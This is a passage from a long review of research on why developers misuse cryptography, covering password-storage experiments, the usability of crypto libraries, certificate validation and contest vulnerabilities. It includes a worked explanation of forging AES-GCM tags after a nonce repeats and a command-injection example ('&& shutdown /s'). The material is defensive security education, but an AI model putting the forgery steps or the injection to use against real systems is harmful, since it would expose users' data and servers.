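Prompting made freelancers much more likely to do something to protect the passwords. Eighteen of the 21 prompted freelancers did so in their first version, compared with seven of the 22 unprompted ones. Prompting had much less effect on which method they chose. Six of those 18 used a slow hash, as did two of those seven. The proportions are similar, though seven people are too few for a firm comparison.

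Naiakshina and colleagues count any hash as secure, including unsalted MD5. By that standard, 13 prompted freelancers and four unprompted ones delivered secure first versions, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.03 after correction for multiple tests). The researchers left one unprompted freelancer out of the test because that person suspected the job was a study. By the end, 29 of the 43 freelancers had used a hash, but only 11 had combined a slow hash with a random salt.

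The eight freelancers who used Base64 left the passwords unprotected, since anyone can decode it without a key. One said they had "encrypted it so the clear password is not visible", and another said "It is very tough to decrypt". The client had complained about readable passwords, and Base64 made them unreadable at a glance, which seemed to be what the request asked for. One of the eight made the change in three minutes.

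Six freelancers used reversible encryption. Almost all built the key from the website's name and another word, such as "registration". Many used "encryption" and "hashing" interchangeably. One said they had used a hashing algorithm but had actually used AES.

One of those who chose MD5 called the request "a piece of cake" and finished in ten minutes. Another had used it many times and had "not faced any security issues". A developer who stores passwords badly usually notices no problem until somebody steals the database, and may not hear about the theft. Three freelancers said they had tested their solutions for security, although they had used MD5, reversible encryption and Base64.

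Not all of these choices came from ignorance. One prompted freelancer knew Base64 was the wrong technique and submitted it anyway, and another knew MD5 was out of date. Several thought the client was responsible for requesting security. One who received the follow-up request asked for another €20 to do the work. The offer in the paper's title, "If you want, I can store the encrypted password", came from a freelancer whose instructions had already asked for secure storage.

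The researchers traced the code of 16 freelancers to web pages, sometimes because the freelancers had left in the original comments. Six of the 16 had copied MD5, one SHA-1, two reversible encryption, four bcrypt and three PBKDF2. (The paper's table marks 17 people as having copied.) Most of the good solutions and many of the bad ones were therefore copied, and some of the other code may also have come from pages the researchers didn't find.

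### Payment

Among the freelancers included in the statistical test, 11 of the 22 offered €200 hashed the passwords in their first version, compared with 6 of the 20 offered €100. The difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.22 before correction). With roughly ten people in each combination of payment and prompting, the experiment could detect only large effects, and Naiakshina and colleagues recommend testing the effect of payment again.

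Payment had a clearer effect on whether freelancers took the job. When the description asked for secure storage, 11 of 31 freelancers accepted €100 and 14 of 20 accepted €200. When it didn't mention security, 12 of 18 accepted €100. Many freelancers apparently saw security as extra work that deserved extra money. Because more people turned down the prompted job, the prompted and unprompted groups may have differed from the start. The experiment would overstate the effect of prompting if those who declined felt least able to do the job, and understate it if they were the ones who knew how much work it involved.

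### How long each method delays a thief

The freelancers' choices differ enormously in how much they slow down a thief who has copied the database. Take passwords of exactly eight characters, made up of lower-case letters and digits. There are 36 possible characters in each position, so the number of passwords is

36⁸ = 2,821,109,907,456, or about 2.8 × 10¹².

To use round numbers for illustration, the thief's hardware might compute 100 billion MD5 hashes per second but only 5,000 bcrypt hashes per second at a cost factor of 10, Spring's default at the time. Real speeds depend on the hardware. At this setting, bcrypt repeats its slow setup 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times for each guess, and each increase of one in the cost factor doubles the work.

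| Storage method | Time to try every password | For 1,000 users |
|---|---|---|
| Base64 | no guessing needed | no guessing needed |
| MD5 without a salt | 28 seconds | 28 seconds |
| MD5 with a random salt | 28 seconds per user | about 8 hours |
| bcrypt at cost 10 | about 18 years per user | about 18,000 years |

On average, the thief finds a particular password halfway through. Reversible encryption would also need no guessing if the thief found the key.

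Slow hashing gives much less protection to a user with a common password. A thief with a list of the million most likely passwords can try them all against one bcrypt hash in 200 seconds at the assumed speed.

The calculation also shows a weakness in the seven-point score. One freelancer used MD5 with a random salt and received four points, while unsalted SHA-256 received two. Both hashes are fast to compute, so a thief with this hardware could quickly find an eight-character password of this kind in either case. The score gives each feature about the same weight, although the number of iterations matters far more here than the length of the hash. It also gives a full point for 10,000 iterations of PBKDF2, a threshold that reflects the standards of 2017 and is far below OWASP's later minimum.

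### Company developers

The last group in the series was 36 company developers, whom the researchers recruited through their employers and the business network Xing. *Don't Blame Developers!* (Naiakshina, 2020), a doctoral dissertation on the whole series, reports that these developers did the same kind of task in Spring or JSF, with and without prompting. Unlike the freelancers, they knew the task was for research.

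They submitted significantly more secure solutions than the students, and chose better settings than the students or the freelancers. But prompting still made a significant difference. So did the framework, with better settings in Spring than in JSF. In the student study alone, Spring's advantage was not significant after correction for multiple tests, although every student who finished secure storage with Spring scored six.

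Company developers may therefore know more about storing passwords securely and still not do it unless asked. An older programming contest for professional teams had a similar result. According to Naiakshina and colleagues, Finifter and Wagner examined nine versions of a web application from the contest and found that the developers didn't use the support for secure password storage that many of their frameworks offered.

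### Asking developers to write a specification

The Bonn prompts called for security without specifying what it required. Developers who have to write out the requirements first might notice the need for a salt or a slow hash. Hallett and colleagues (2021) tested this by having some developers write a specification before the password-storage code. Writing the specification first had only a small effect on security, and the researchers concluded that lists of requirements were not working.

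This differs from the Bonn prompts because developers can only specify what they already know. Someone who thinks Base64 is encryption could write "encrypt the password" in the specification, then use Base64 and consider the requirement met. A client who specified bcrypt with a particular work factor would leave less room for this mistake, but would already have to know what to specify and would have to raise the work factor as hardware improved.

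### Whether the deception mattered

The Bonn researchers deceived participants in two ways. They hid their interest in security from the unprompted groups and the existence of a study from the freelancers. The first deception seems necessary for finding out whether developers think of security unprompted. In a trial before the 2017 study, some unprompted students knew how to store passwords securely but hadn't thought it was needed until they reached the questions about password storage in the final survey. They then went back and added it to their code.

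Concealing that the job was a study seems to have mattered less. Naiakshina, Danilova and Smith (2022), in *Lessons Learned in Five Years of Conducting Security Studies With Software Developers*, report that Danilova's team repeated the freelancer experiment in 2020 but told participants it was research. The results did not differ significantly from those of the original experiment, which was presented as a real job. This weakens the students' claim that they would have behaved differently for an employer. However, the original groups were so small that a moderate effect of deception could have gone undetected.

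Even with a real client, the freelancers' task still differed from ordinary work. They worked alone for a stranger, on a small job with no colleagues to review their code. Several students had said that in a company they would expect a supervisor or security expert to check their code.

### Whether students can stand in for professionals

Students are much easier to recruit than company developers. Naiakshina and colleagues conclude that students are suitable for comparing conditions, such as prompted with unprompted or Spring with JSF, because the differences had the same direction for students and professionals. Students are less suitable for estimating how many professionals would make a mistake, since the company developers did better in absolute terms.

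The freelancers performed more like the students. Without a prompt, none of the 20 students and four of the 22 freelancers hashed the passwords at first, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.12). Among prompted participants using JSF, three of ten students and five of 21 freelancers initially delivered a slow hash with a random salt. Being paid for programming doesn't seem to have given the freelancers much of an advantage on this task.

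The design of the task may matter more than who does it. In an online study by Acar's team, 307 GitHub users completed short exercises, one of which was filling in a single function to store login details. The instructions didn't ask for security, yet only 17.4% stored the passwords in plain text. Naiakshina and colleagues note that these users had more experience than the students, but think the short, direct task probably helped too. In the Bonn experiments, the password was one field among several, and participants had to connect a web page to a database before they could store anything. The result of zero out of 20 therefore applies to students doing that particular task, and a shorter exercise could make developers look much more careful than they would be on a larger project.

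In 2021, Danilova's team also asked 44 freelancers to review working code that stored passwords insecurely. According to Naiakshina and colleagues, this took less time than the programming experiments and gave similar results for security awareness and prompting. A review can show whether a developer notices the insecure storage, but not whether the same developer would replace it with bcrypt or with Base64.

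## Experiments on the design of cryptographic libraries

One student in the Bonn experiments scored well without understanding hashing, because the designers of Spring's password function had already made the difficult choices. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, and Matthew Smith, one of the Bonn researchers, think all cryptographic libraries should work this way. In *Developers are Not the Enemy!* (2016), they complain that library designers treat programmers as experts who should know better, and they want designers to build for ordinary developers instead.

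In a press report quoted by the blogger Durusau, a security expert named Eiram puts more of the burden on developers, saying the problem "ultimately comes down to better education of programmers". In the same report, Green blames the libraries.

Green and Smith propose ten principles, which draw on older advice about designing programming interfaces in general, according to *Don't forget your classics* (2021). For instance, a library should have safe defaults, produce a visible error when used incorrectly, and offer a testing mode so that developers don't have to switch off security by hand. The principle most relevant to rote compliance is that a library should be easy to learn without cryptographic expertise. H-BRS's *Usable Crypto APIs*, a summary of the principles, explains that developers should "not need to understand the background" to use a library correctly.

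### Java's default mode

Java's standard encryption library falls well short of this. A developer can ask it for AES in either of these ways:

```
Cipher.getInstance("AES")                  names no mode, so Java uses ECB
Cipher.getInstance("AES/GCM/NoPadding")    names GCM
```

The shorter line looks complete and causes no error. In the 2013 scan by Egele's team, far more apps used ECB because of this default than specified it explicitly, though ECB has since become less common.

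Changing the default would be awkward because existing programs could no longer read data they had encrypted in ECB. Most other modes also need an IV for decryption, and code written for ECB doesn't store one.

### Five Python libraries

*Comparing the Usability of Cryptographic APIs* (Acar, Backes and colleagues, 2017) tested whether easier libraries lead to more secure code. The researchers recruited Python developers through GitHub. They sent about 52,000 emails, and 256 people completed the study without pay. About three quarters of the participants programmed as part of their main job, and a similar share had no security background.

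The researchers assigned each participant one of five libraries. Only the designers of cryptography.io, Keyczar and PyNaCl said they had aimed for ease of use. The other two libraries were PyCrypto, the most popular of the five, and M2Crypto. Some participants had to generate a secret key, store it in a password-protected file, and use it to encrypt and decrypt text. The others did similar tasks with public-key encryption and also had to validate a certificate.

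The instructions described an app for volunteers who collect evidence of things like human trafficking. Participants were told that somebody might seize and hack the volunteers' devices, so they had good reason to think about security. The researchers counted a working solution as secure only if every choice in it was acceptable.

The table compares each library with PyCrypto on the secret-key tasks. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

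| Library | Designed for ease of use | Odds that a solution worked | Odds that a working solution was secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyCrypto | no | 1 | 1 |
| M2Crypto | no | 0.26* | 2.2 |
| cryptography.io | yes | 1.7 | 19* |
| Keyczar | yes | 0.10* | 25* |
| PyNaCl | yes | 1.6 | 11* |

In the original experiment, 15% of working solutions were secure with PyCrypto and 70% with cryptography.io, according to *Write, Read, or Fix?* (Fulton, Lewis and colleagues, 2024), which repeated part of the experiment. The odds ratio of 19 therefore doesn't mean that 19 times as many solutions were secure.

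The easier libraries did better mostly because they didn't offer choices that participants got wrong with PyCrypto. The researchers counted 23 insecure modes, 29 constant IVs and 17 weak ciphers when participants encrypted text with PyCrypto, and none with cryptography.io, Keyczar or PyNaCl. PyCrypto used ECB unless told otherwise, and its default IV was empty.

Many participants gave up, which weakens the comparison. Those using Keyczar or M2Crypto had about half the odds of finishing as those using PyCrypto. The people who persisted with a difficult library may have been more capable, which would make its results look better.

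### Documentation and missing features

Code written with Keyczar had the highest odds of being secure, but few participants got the library to work. Its documentation, which one participant called "awful", was an 11-page technical report with a few abbreviated examples. Developers were also meant to generate keys with a separate command-line tool.

Participants using Keyczar completed 16 of their 40 secret-key tasks, and 12 of those solutions were secure, so they solved 30% of the tasks securely. The figure was about 63% for cryptography.io and 13% for PyCrypto. Keyczar did better than PyCrypto on this measure, but a developer at work who can't get Keyczar running may well switch to PyCrypto, which participants found much easier to use.

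PyNaCl had good documentation but lacked a feature that the task required. To protect a key with a password, a program has to derive a second key from the password, and this version of PyNaCl had no function for that. Participants wrote their own, often with a single fast hash, and the researchers counted 17 insecure homemade methods in the secret-key tasks. The same developers had made no mistakes with modes or IVs. (Later versions of PyNaCl include password-based key derivation.)

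cryptography.io divides its functions into a simple layer called "recipes" and a low-level one called "hazmat", short for hazardous materials. Every working solution to the secret-key encryption task was secure, and participants could do that task with recipes alone. Storing the key required hazmat, and only 30% of those solutions were secure. Ten used a constant salt, although the example in the documentation used a random one. The documentation didn't explain why the salt had to be random, so a developer could easily have taken it for an arbitrary value.

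None of the 24 working solutions for certificate validation was secure. PyCrypto did not support the task, and Keyczar and PyNaCl supported it only through workarounds.

Search results seem to have influenced developers' choices when a library left options open. Eleven participants using PyCrypto chose the outdated cipher DES, and nine of them cited blog or Stack Overflow posts that contained insecure code. M2Crypto also let developers choose a cipher, but nobody using it chose a weak one. The top Google results for PyCrypto used DES, while those for M2Crypto used AES. This fits the earlier finding that developers' sources affect the security of their code, though here the researchers didn't control which pages people read.

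Acar and colleagues conclude that good documentation and support for related tasks matter at least as much as a simple interface. Because they compared whole libraries, they couldn't measure each factor's effect separately. Their results are still evidence against Green and Smith's hope that developers could use a cryptographic library without documentation.

*Usability Smells* (Patnaik, Hallett and Rashid, 2019) found related problems in 2,317 Stack Overflow questions about seven libraries, including NaCl and libsodium, which are advertised as usable. Developers often asked for missing documentation or example code. These questions show where developers got stuck, but they are less useful for finding silent faults, because someone who gets ECB by default has no reason to ask about it.

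In 78 of 396 working solutions (20%), the developer believed the code was secure but the researchers judged it insecure. The rate of this false confidence did not differ significantly between libraries.

### Repeating the experiment

Fulton and colleagues gave the secret-key tasks to freelancers and students, using the old versions of PyCrypto and cryptography.io because the libraries' maintainers had since fixed many of the insecure defaults. The 35 people who wrote code from scratch produced 30 working solutions with PyCrypto, of which 13 were secure, and 20 with cryptography.io, of which 14 were secure. The difference was again significant, though smaller than in 2017.

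The advantage disappeared when other participants had to repair code that already contained faults. About a third of the working solutions were secure with either library. Everyone in this group began by running the code, and 31 of the 40 moved on as soon as it ran. The group found only 24 of the 200 security faults. Another group, who could only read the code, found 75 of 185. An easy interface can stop developers from writing faults, but it helps less with finding faults in existing code, especially if developers rely on functional tests.

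### Warnings from the library

A library can also keep its insecure options and warn developers who use them. *The Wrong Level of Abstraction*, a post on the programming blog Coding Horror, describes an imaginary cartoon paperclip that pops up to suggest alternatives to an outdated cipher. In *Developers Deserve Security Warnings, Too*, Gorski, Lo Iacono and colleagues (2018) tested warnings by modifying PyCrypto so that a weak cipher, ECB mode or an outdated hash function triggered a message in the developer's console. The message gave the line of code responsible, explained the risk, suggested a replacement and told developers how to turn the warning off.

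Fifty-three developers completed the study, which reused the two secret-key tasks and the story about volunteers in danger. The modified library displayed a warning for 11 solutions, and developers made eight of them secure. With the ordinary library, 22 solutions would have triggered the warning, and developers made only one of them secure. The odds of a secure result were therefore

(8 × 21) / (3 × 1) = 56

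times as high with a warning (p < 0.01). The effect is clearly large, but with so few solutions its exact size is very uncertain.

The warning appeared for only half of the 22 solutions in its group that were insecure or started out that way. It did not cover constant IVs, which are harder for a library to detect because a constant IV can look just like a random one in a single call. Among working solutions, 51% of those written with the modified library were secure, compared with 27% of those written with the ordinary one.

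The warning recommended AES in CTR mode, which turns AES into a source of random-looking bits, but five developers who followed the warning switched to AES in CBC mode instead. Two of the five seem to have had trouble getting the suggested code to run. CTR was also an imperfect recommendation because it doesn't detect tampering. A developer who follows a warning by rote will also copy any errors its author made.

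Each developer saw the warnings in a single session. Gorski and colleagues planned a longer field experiment to find out whether people start to ignore the warnings. They also compared their results with those for FixDroid, an add-on for Android's programming tool that highlights insecure code as the developer types. In an experiment by Nguyen and others, FixDroid users wrote significantly more secure code.

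### Libraries that remove the choice

Misuse-resistant design means building a library or algorithm so that likely mistakes are impossible or do little harm. Removing an option is often more reliable than warning about it. HackerNoon's *Implementing LICMA Python and Java Analysis Components for Crypto Misuse Detection* describes a scanner meant to check Python programs against the six rules from Egele's study. Its developers had to leave out the rule against fixed seeds because the five Python libraries they covered were designed so that programmers couldn't break it.

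NaCl and libsodium, the library based on it that PyNaCl uses, apply the same idea to encryption. A developer using PyNaCl can encrypt a message with one line:

```
SecretBox(key).encrypt(message)
```

PyNaCl encrypts with a fixed method that also detects tampering, so the line of code doesn't specify a cipher, mode or IV. The version in the 2017 experiment still required the developer to supply a nonce, but later versions generate a random one by default. The nonce is 24 bytes long, so the chance of two random nonces matching is negligible.

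Google's Tink works in a similar way. A Tink key comes with its algorithm and settings, and the library generates the IV. In the Java version, developers must use a class with "Insecure" in its name to write a key to a file unencrypted. A reviewer can find this mistake with a text search, although the class name doesn't prevent it. Acar's team tested Keyczar, an earlier Google library, so their results don't show how well developers use Tink.

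### One repeated nonce under GCM

Some programs can't guarantee a fresh nonce. For example, restoring a backup can return a counter to an old value. If a nonce repeats, the damage depends on the algorithm.

AES-GCM uses the key and nonce to generate a keystream, S, which is as long as the message and looks random. The ciphertext is C = M ⊕ S. If a program encrypts two messages, M and M′, under the same key and nonce, both use the same keystream, and it cancels out:

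C ⊕ C′ = (M ⊕ S) ⊕ (M′ ⊕ S) = M ⊕ M′

Suppose the messages are SEND and HOLD. Written as hexadecimal byte values, they are:

```
M   = SEND      53 45 4E 44
M′  = HOLD      48 4F 4C 44
C ⊕ C′          1B 0A 02 00
```

The eavesdropper sees only the ciphertexts and can compute the last line from them. The 00 at the end shows that both messages end in the same letter. If the eavesdropper knows that the first message was SEND, they can combine it with the last line to get HOLD.

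The repeat also breaks GCM's protection against tampering. GCM attaches a tag, T, to each ciphertext, and the receiver rejects a message if its tag is wrong. For a message of one block with no other data attached, the tag is

T = C·H² ⊕ L·H ⊕ P

H is a secret value that depends only on the key, L records the length of the message, and P is a secret mask that depends on the key and nonce. The dot stands for a kind of multiplication on 128-bit blocks that also allows division. If the nonce repeats and the messages have the same length, the last two terms cancel:

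T ⊕ T′ = (C ⊕ C′)·H²

The attacker has seen both tags and both ciphertexts. If the messages differ, the attacker can divide to get H², which has exactly one square root, H. (Longer messages may leave several candidates for H, which the attacker can test.)

Since H is the same for every message under that key, the attacker can take any other message, work out its mask P from its tag, change the ciphertext and compute a valid new tag. Flipping a bit of the ciphertext flips the same bit of the message, so an attacker who knows a payment amount and its position in the message can replace it with another amount.

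### The same mistake under GCM-SIV

AES-GCM-SIV computes the tag first, from the key, the nonce and the whole message, then uses it as the starting point for the keystream. If the nonce repeats but the messages differ, the tags will almost certainly differ too, so each message gets its own keystream. An eavesdropper who combines the ciphertexts of SEND and HOLD gets what looks like noise. Because the tag is the output of AES, the attacker can't solve for a secret value as they could with GCM.

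If the two messages are identical, though, so are their ciphertexts and tags. A repeated nonce therefore reveals nothing about the messages' contents except whether they are the same.

Even with GCM-SIV, if a program always uses the same nonce and only ever sends "yes" or "no", an eavesdropper who learns one answer can read all the others. The program would also lose the IND-CPA game to the attack that works against CBC with a constant IV. GCM-SIV makes an occasional accident much less harmful, but a developer who therefore decides to hard-code the nonce gives up part of the protection. GCM-SIV also has to read the whole message before it can output any ciphertext, so it is unsuitable for encrypting a long stream as it arrives.

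### What the developer still has to decide

None of these designs can detect whether a key is secret, so a developer can still pass a hard-coded key to `SecretBox`. In 18 solutions from the 2017 experiment, across all five libraries, participants stored the secret key unencrypted even though the instructions warned that somebody might seize the device.

The developer also has to choose the right operation. The freelancers in the Bonn experiments who encrypted passwords instead of hashing them could have made the same mistake with Tink or libsodium. Functions named after a purpose, such as "store a password", would help more than functions named after a technique. Acar and colleagues recommend building libraries around complete tasks for this reason, but acknowledge that designers may be unable to predict every task.

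The evidence supports Green and Smith's position for decisions that a library can make on its own, such as the block mode and the IV, where the designer's understanding could replace the user's. Developers who had never thought about block modes could avoid a bad one by using cryptography.io's recipes. Participants with a security background did somewhat better overall in the 2017 experiment, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.083).

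The library designer's choices could no longer substitute for the developer's understanding once a task went beyond what the designer had provided. Participants using PyNaCl then had to derive a key themselves, and those using cryptography.io had to choose a salt. These steps required knowledge that they had not needed until then, and the interface did not indicate this.

Users also depend on the designer to keep the library up to date. PyCrypto's last update was in June 2014, yet Gorski and colleagues still described it as widely used four years later. Keyczar's maintainers have abandoned it. A developer who chose either library because experts had made the decisions would have to notice that those experts had stopped maintaining it.

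## What developers understood when they made the mistake

A good library can spare developers a decision they would have got wrong, but the experiments on libraries don't show why developers would have made the mistake. The same insecure line of code can come from a developer who never learned the rule, one who didn't think of it while working on something else, or one who broke it knowingly. To tell these cases apart, researchers have interviewed developers, looked for signs of their reasoning in their programs, and checked whether experienced developers make fewer mistakes.

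### Why apps accepted any certificate

For *Rethinking SSL Development in an Appified World* (2013), Fahl, Harbach and colleagues emailed the 78 developers of 82 Android and iPhone apps with broken certificate validation. Thirty-nine replied, and 14 agreed to an interview. Those who declined often cited constraints from their legal departments.

Five of the 14 had turned validation off during development because their test servers used self-signed certificates, then forgotten to turn it back on. Three recognised that this was a serious threat, but the other two still saw no problem after the researchers explained it. One developer objected that they had connected a phone to a laptop's wifi hotspot, recorded the traffic with Wireshark, and found only encrypted data.

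The developer's observation was correct, but it applied only to an attacker who records traffic as it passes, as Wireshark does. An interceptor would pose as the server and could read everything. The developer knew how to test whether a connection was encrypted, but apparently didn't know that certificates exist to establish who is at the other end.

Other developers wanted to use self-signed certificates in the finished app. One chose them because they were free, and recalled that the forum post containing the code said only that it made such certificates work. Another team had a client whose certificate came from an authority that Android didn't recognise. The team added code to get the connection working and didn't realise what else the code allowed.

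After hearing from the researchers, one company tried to fix its app by adding a hostname check, but the app still accepted self-signed certificates. Anyone can write any hostname into a certificate they sign themselves, so the new check didn't stop an interceptor. The company believed it had strengthened its security. This is a fairly pure case of rote compliance, since the company added a standard check without the condition that makes it work.

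Some developers knew their code could cause problems but saw no other way to support customers who used self-signed certificates. The developer of an app that connected to users' blogs accepted every certificate because some blogs had self-signed ones and Android had no ready-made warning to show instead. A few iPhone developers had made no decision about certificates. One had trusted a widely used networking library that left validation off by default. Another conducted security audits, but they didn't cover certificate validation.

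Fahl and colleagues conclude that many of these developers only partly understood how certificates work, and that most of the faults were unintentional. Only one developer said that insecure connections shouldn't be taken too seriously. But people who agree to discuss a security fault with researchers probably care about security more than those who don't reply, so the interviews may understate how many developers are indifferent.

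### What happened after developers learned of the fault

If ignorance of the fault were the only obstacle, telling developers about it should have led most of them to fix it. Fahl and colleagues told all 78 about the vulnerability and its possible consequences, then downloaded the apps again three months later. Developers had fixed 21 and left 51 unfixed, and six were no longer available. (The paper's figure of 73% not fixed includes those six.)

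Nine of the 14 interviewed developers fixed their apps, compared with 12 of the other 64. The researchers had offered the interviewed developers explanations and code, which may have helped, but these developers were probably also more motivated to begin with. Even with code from the researchers, one company needed two attempts to fix its online banking app.

Seven developers made their apps accept only particular certificates, a stricter check called pinning. The developers who received help with this agreed it was a great way to increase security, but said they wouldn't have known how to do it alone. They, at least, seem to have lacked practical knowledge.

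### What Java developers find hard

In *Jumping through hoops*, Nadi, Krüger and colleagues (2016) investigated what makes Java's cryptographic libraries difficult to use. They analyzed popular Stack Overflow posts, ran a pilot survey of the site's users, studied how open-source programs use cryptography, and ran a larger survey of developers who had used the libraries.

*API Blindspots* (Oliveira, Lin and colleagues, 2018) summarises the obstacles that Nadi's team identified: poor documentation, poorly designed libraries and developers' lack of cryptographic knowledge. These are hard to separate in practice. For example, documentation that doesn't mention that ECB reveals repetition is a problem mainly for developers who don't already know it.

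Maintainers of open-source Java projects gave similar explanations when researchers reported cryptographic misuse to them. *Java Cryptography Uses in the Wild* concludes from their feedback that documentation rarely warns about security, that developers can overlook misuse in other people's code, and that some misuse is harmless in context. The paper warns against blindly blaming developers. Maintainers have an interest in blaming the documentation, but the cryptography.io documentation supports their complaint, since it didn't explain why a salt had to be random.

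### Slips, omissions and misunderstandings

In *Understanding security mistakes developers make*, Votipka, Fulton and colleagues (2020) inferred the causes of mistakes from code rather than from interviews, which depend on what developers remember and are willing to admit. They examined 94 entries to a secure-programming contest in which teams had just under two weeks to build one of three programs. The programs were a log that an attacker without the key shouldn't be able to read or alter, a system for handling messages between a bank and a cash machine, and a database with rules about who could see what.

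Teams earned points for correctness, speed and, in some contests, optional features. Rival teams then received the source code and earned points by breaking it, while the team they attacked lost points. The researchers also searched for faults themselves, and identified 182 distinct vulnerabilities in total, which they sorted into three kinds.

| Kind of fault | What the team did | Projects | Share of 94 |
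|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | Never attempted a necessary measure | 47 | 50% |
| Misunderstanding | Attempted a measure but got the concept wrong | 53 | 56% |
| Slip | Chose a sound measure but made a programming error | 20 | 21% |

Many projects had more than one kind of fault. The paper's headline figure, that 78% of projects showed misunderstandings of security concepts, also includes omissions.

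Teams seldom forgot obvious measures such as encryption, which was missing from only five of the 79 projects that needed it. But 23 of the 79 had no message authentication code, so an attacker could change the encrypted data undetected. Votipka and colleagues call such requirements unintuitive, because a developer who wants to keep data secret will think of encryption before thinking of tampering.

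In one of the bank projects, the team encrypted its messages with a function called `secretbox`, much like the one in PyNaCl, and had to supply a nonce for each message. For the nonce, it used a counter that started at 1337 and increased by one after every message. But the program reset the counter each time the cash machine began a new transaction, so messages to the bank reused the same nonce. The bank's own counter also started at 1337, so the first messages in each direction shared a nonce too. The team evidently knew that a nonce should change, but not that it must never repeat while the same key is in use.

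In another bank project, the team made a mistake in its protection against replay attacks, in which an attacker records a valid message, such as a withdrawal, and sends it again. The program checked each message's nonce against a list of nonces it had already seen, but the team forgot to add new nonces to the list. The rest of the code suggests that the team understood the check's purpose.

Slips were also the easiest faults for others to find. Rival teams exploited all but one of them, compared with only 12 of the 26 faults in which a team had used a fixed value, such as a constant IV or key, where it needed an unpredictable one. Some of these fixed-value faults are easy to see in the code but take a lot of work to exploit. A developer who waits for somebody to demonstrate an attack may therefore never hear about a misunderstanding.

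Votipka and colleagues could see what a team had done but usually had to guess why. They classed one project as a misunderstanding because the team had switched off a database library's protection against tampering. They knew the reason was speed only because the team's note on the change read "Improve performance by disabling per-page MAC protection." Since the contest rewarded speed, the team could have knowingly accepted the risk. The researchers suggest that the team may instead have thought a check of the whole database remained, and note that the library's documentation was unclear.

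### Whether experience predicts secure code

In the contest, neither experience nor security training made a significant difference to any kind of vulnerability. Participants averaged 8.9 years of software development experience, and about three quarters of the teams had taken a series of online courses that included software security and cryptography. If missing knowledge caused these mistakes, the more experienced developers should have made fewer of them. The researchers think any effect of experience or the courses is small, though they can't rule one out.

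In *The Impact of Developer Experience in Using Java Cryptography*, Hazhirpasand, Ghafari and colleagues (2019) looked for the same relationship in 2,324 open-source Java projects. They report that developers' experience with Java's cryptographic library did not generally correlate with how well they used it. Their measures of experience included how much code a developer had contributed and how often.

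These measures reflect how much practice a developer has had, and practice teaches little if mistakes have no visible consequences. For example, a developer can use AES in ECB mode for ten years without noticing anything wrong.

Oliveira and colleagues tested whether developers could spot a danger in someone else's code. They gave 109 developers, 70 of them professionals, six short Java programs each and didn't mention security. Four of the six contained a function that developers often misuse. In one, the program changed a server's date by adding the user's text to a system command. The researchers asked what could happen if the user entered arbitrary text. The correct answer was that the program might do more than change the date, because a user who typed a date followed by `&& shutdown /s` could also switch the server off.

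The odds of a correct answer were 0.44 times as high when the program contained one of the risky functions, but developers were about as confident in those answers as in their others. Years of programming, technical expertise, skill in Java, and scores on tests of reasoning and memory did not predict who would notice the danger. The estimate for years of programming was very imprecise, though, with a 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio from 0.15 to 4.45.

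The experiment also provides little evidence about cryptographic misuse. The risky functions lowered accuracy when they handled files and other input or output, but not when they were cryptographic. The cryptographic questions were about mistakes that cut the ciphertext short or make it invalid, such as forgetting the final step of an encryption. An ordinary functional test should reveal many of these mistakes, unlike the use of ECB mode or a constant key.

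Brun, Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment in Python with 129 new developers and 22 new functions. In *Blindspots in Python and Java APIs Result in Vulnerable Code* (2021), they conclude that experience and education alone do not overcome the problem, and that developers need tools that warn them as they write code.

Some studies did find a link between experience and secure code. Votipka and colleagues cite earlier experiments as showing that security experience is associated with more secure code, but general programming experience is not. In the 2026 experiment with Gemini, more experienced programmers wrote more secure code, and in the Bonn experiments the company developers did better than the students. The studies that found no effect mostly measured how long or how much people had programmed, so they can't show that knowledge of attacks makes no difference.

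Votipka and colleagues suggest a different measure, the variety of vulnerabilities a person has seen or read about. An earlier study found that this was the main difference in experience between hackers and software testers. The measure would also fit the developer with Wireshark, who was technically skilled but hadn't understood how an interceptor would attack the app. None of these studies tested whether the measure predicts whether someone writes secure code.

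### Knowledge that developers did not use

Developers can also know about a danger and fail to act on it, and the contest gives some evidence of this. Votipka and colleagues found that the slides from the online courses covered every security measure the contest required. Yet 33 of the teams who had taken the courses, or 55%, omitted at least one of the less intuitive measures. *Build It, Break It, Fix It Contests* (2020), a shorter account of the research, reports that the course sequence lasted 24 weeks and that many competitors had only just completed it. They may not have absorbed the material, or they may have learned it but not recalled it when designing a bank.

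Developers have to divide their attention between security and the task they are working on. Oliveira and colleagues describe earlier research in which developers did not treat security as a priority while coding, but began to think about it once somebody mentioned it. They also cite interviews by Xie and others with professional developers who understood security but left it to other people or processes, an attitude the interviewers called "not-my-problem". Time pressure can make this worse, as it seemed to in the experiment on documentation.

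Reminders can help distinguish inattention from missing knowledge, because a request to "store the passwords securely" doesn't include instructions for doing so. Developers who respond with a slow, salted hash already knew enough or could find out, while those who respond with Base64 lacked the necessary knowledge. Prompting the Bonn freelancers had more effect on whether they protected the passwords than on how they did it. Inattention therefore seems to explain many of the cases where developers left security out, and missing knowledge many of the cases where they tried and failed.

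The contest is consistent with this. Every team knew that security would affect its score, and few could have ignored it entirely, yet misunderstandings still appeared in more than half of the projects. But the teams also had a deadline and could gain points for speed, so the contest doesn't rule out haste as a cause.

### Organisations that build cryptographic products

Most of this research concerns people for whom cryptography was a small part of a larger job. Haney, Theofanos and colleagues (2018), in *We make it a big deal in the company*, instead interviewed 21 highly experienced people from organisations whose products include cryptography. They found that those who did the cryptographic work had deep expertise and that the organisations as a whole were strongly committed to security. The organisations chose their cryptographic resources carefully and had formal, rigorous procedures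 for development and testing.

This is very different from the work of the freelancers who spent a few minutes on a password function, and it suggests that expertise can matter when an organisation gives people the time and authority to use it. The interviews can't show how much expertise, culture and testing each contribute, because these organisations had all three. They also rely on people's accounts of their own organisations, so a scan of the products' code, like the scans of Android apps, would be a better test of whether these organisations make fewer mistakes.

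Even these specialists had trouble with the available tools. Haney and colleagues report that the interviews support earlier findings that cryptographic resources can be hard to use. Haney, Garfinkel and Theofanos (2017) had surveyed 121 people from organisations that develop products with cryptography. They describe usability as one of the challenges that can make such products less secure and slower to develop.

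## Checklists in surgery, aviation and security audits

Checklists in other fields offer some evidence of what rigorous procedures can achieve by themselves. A checklist prompts people to carry out safety steps even when they are tired, hurried or not thinking about the reasons. Researchers have compared patient deaths and complications before and after hospitals adopted surgical checklists, which measures harm more directly than counting insecure programs.

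### Deaths and complications in three surgical studies

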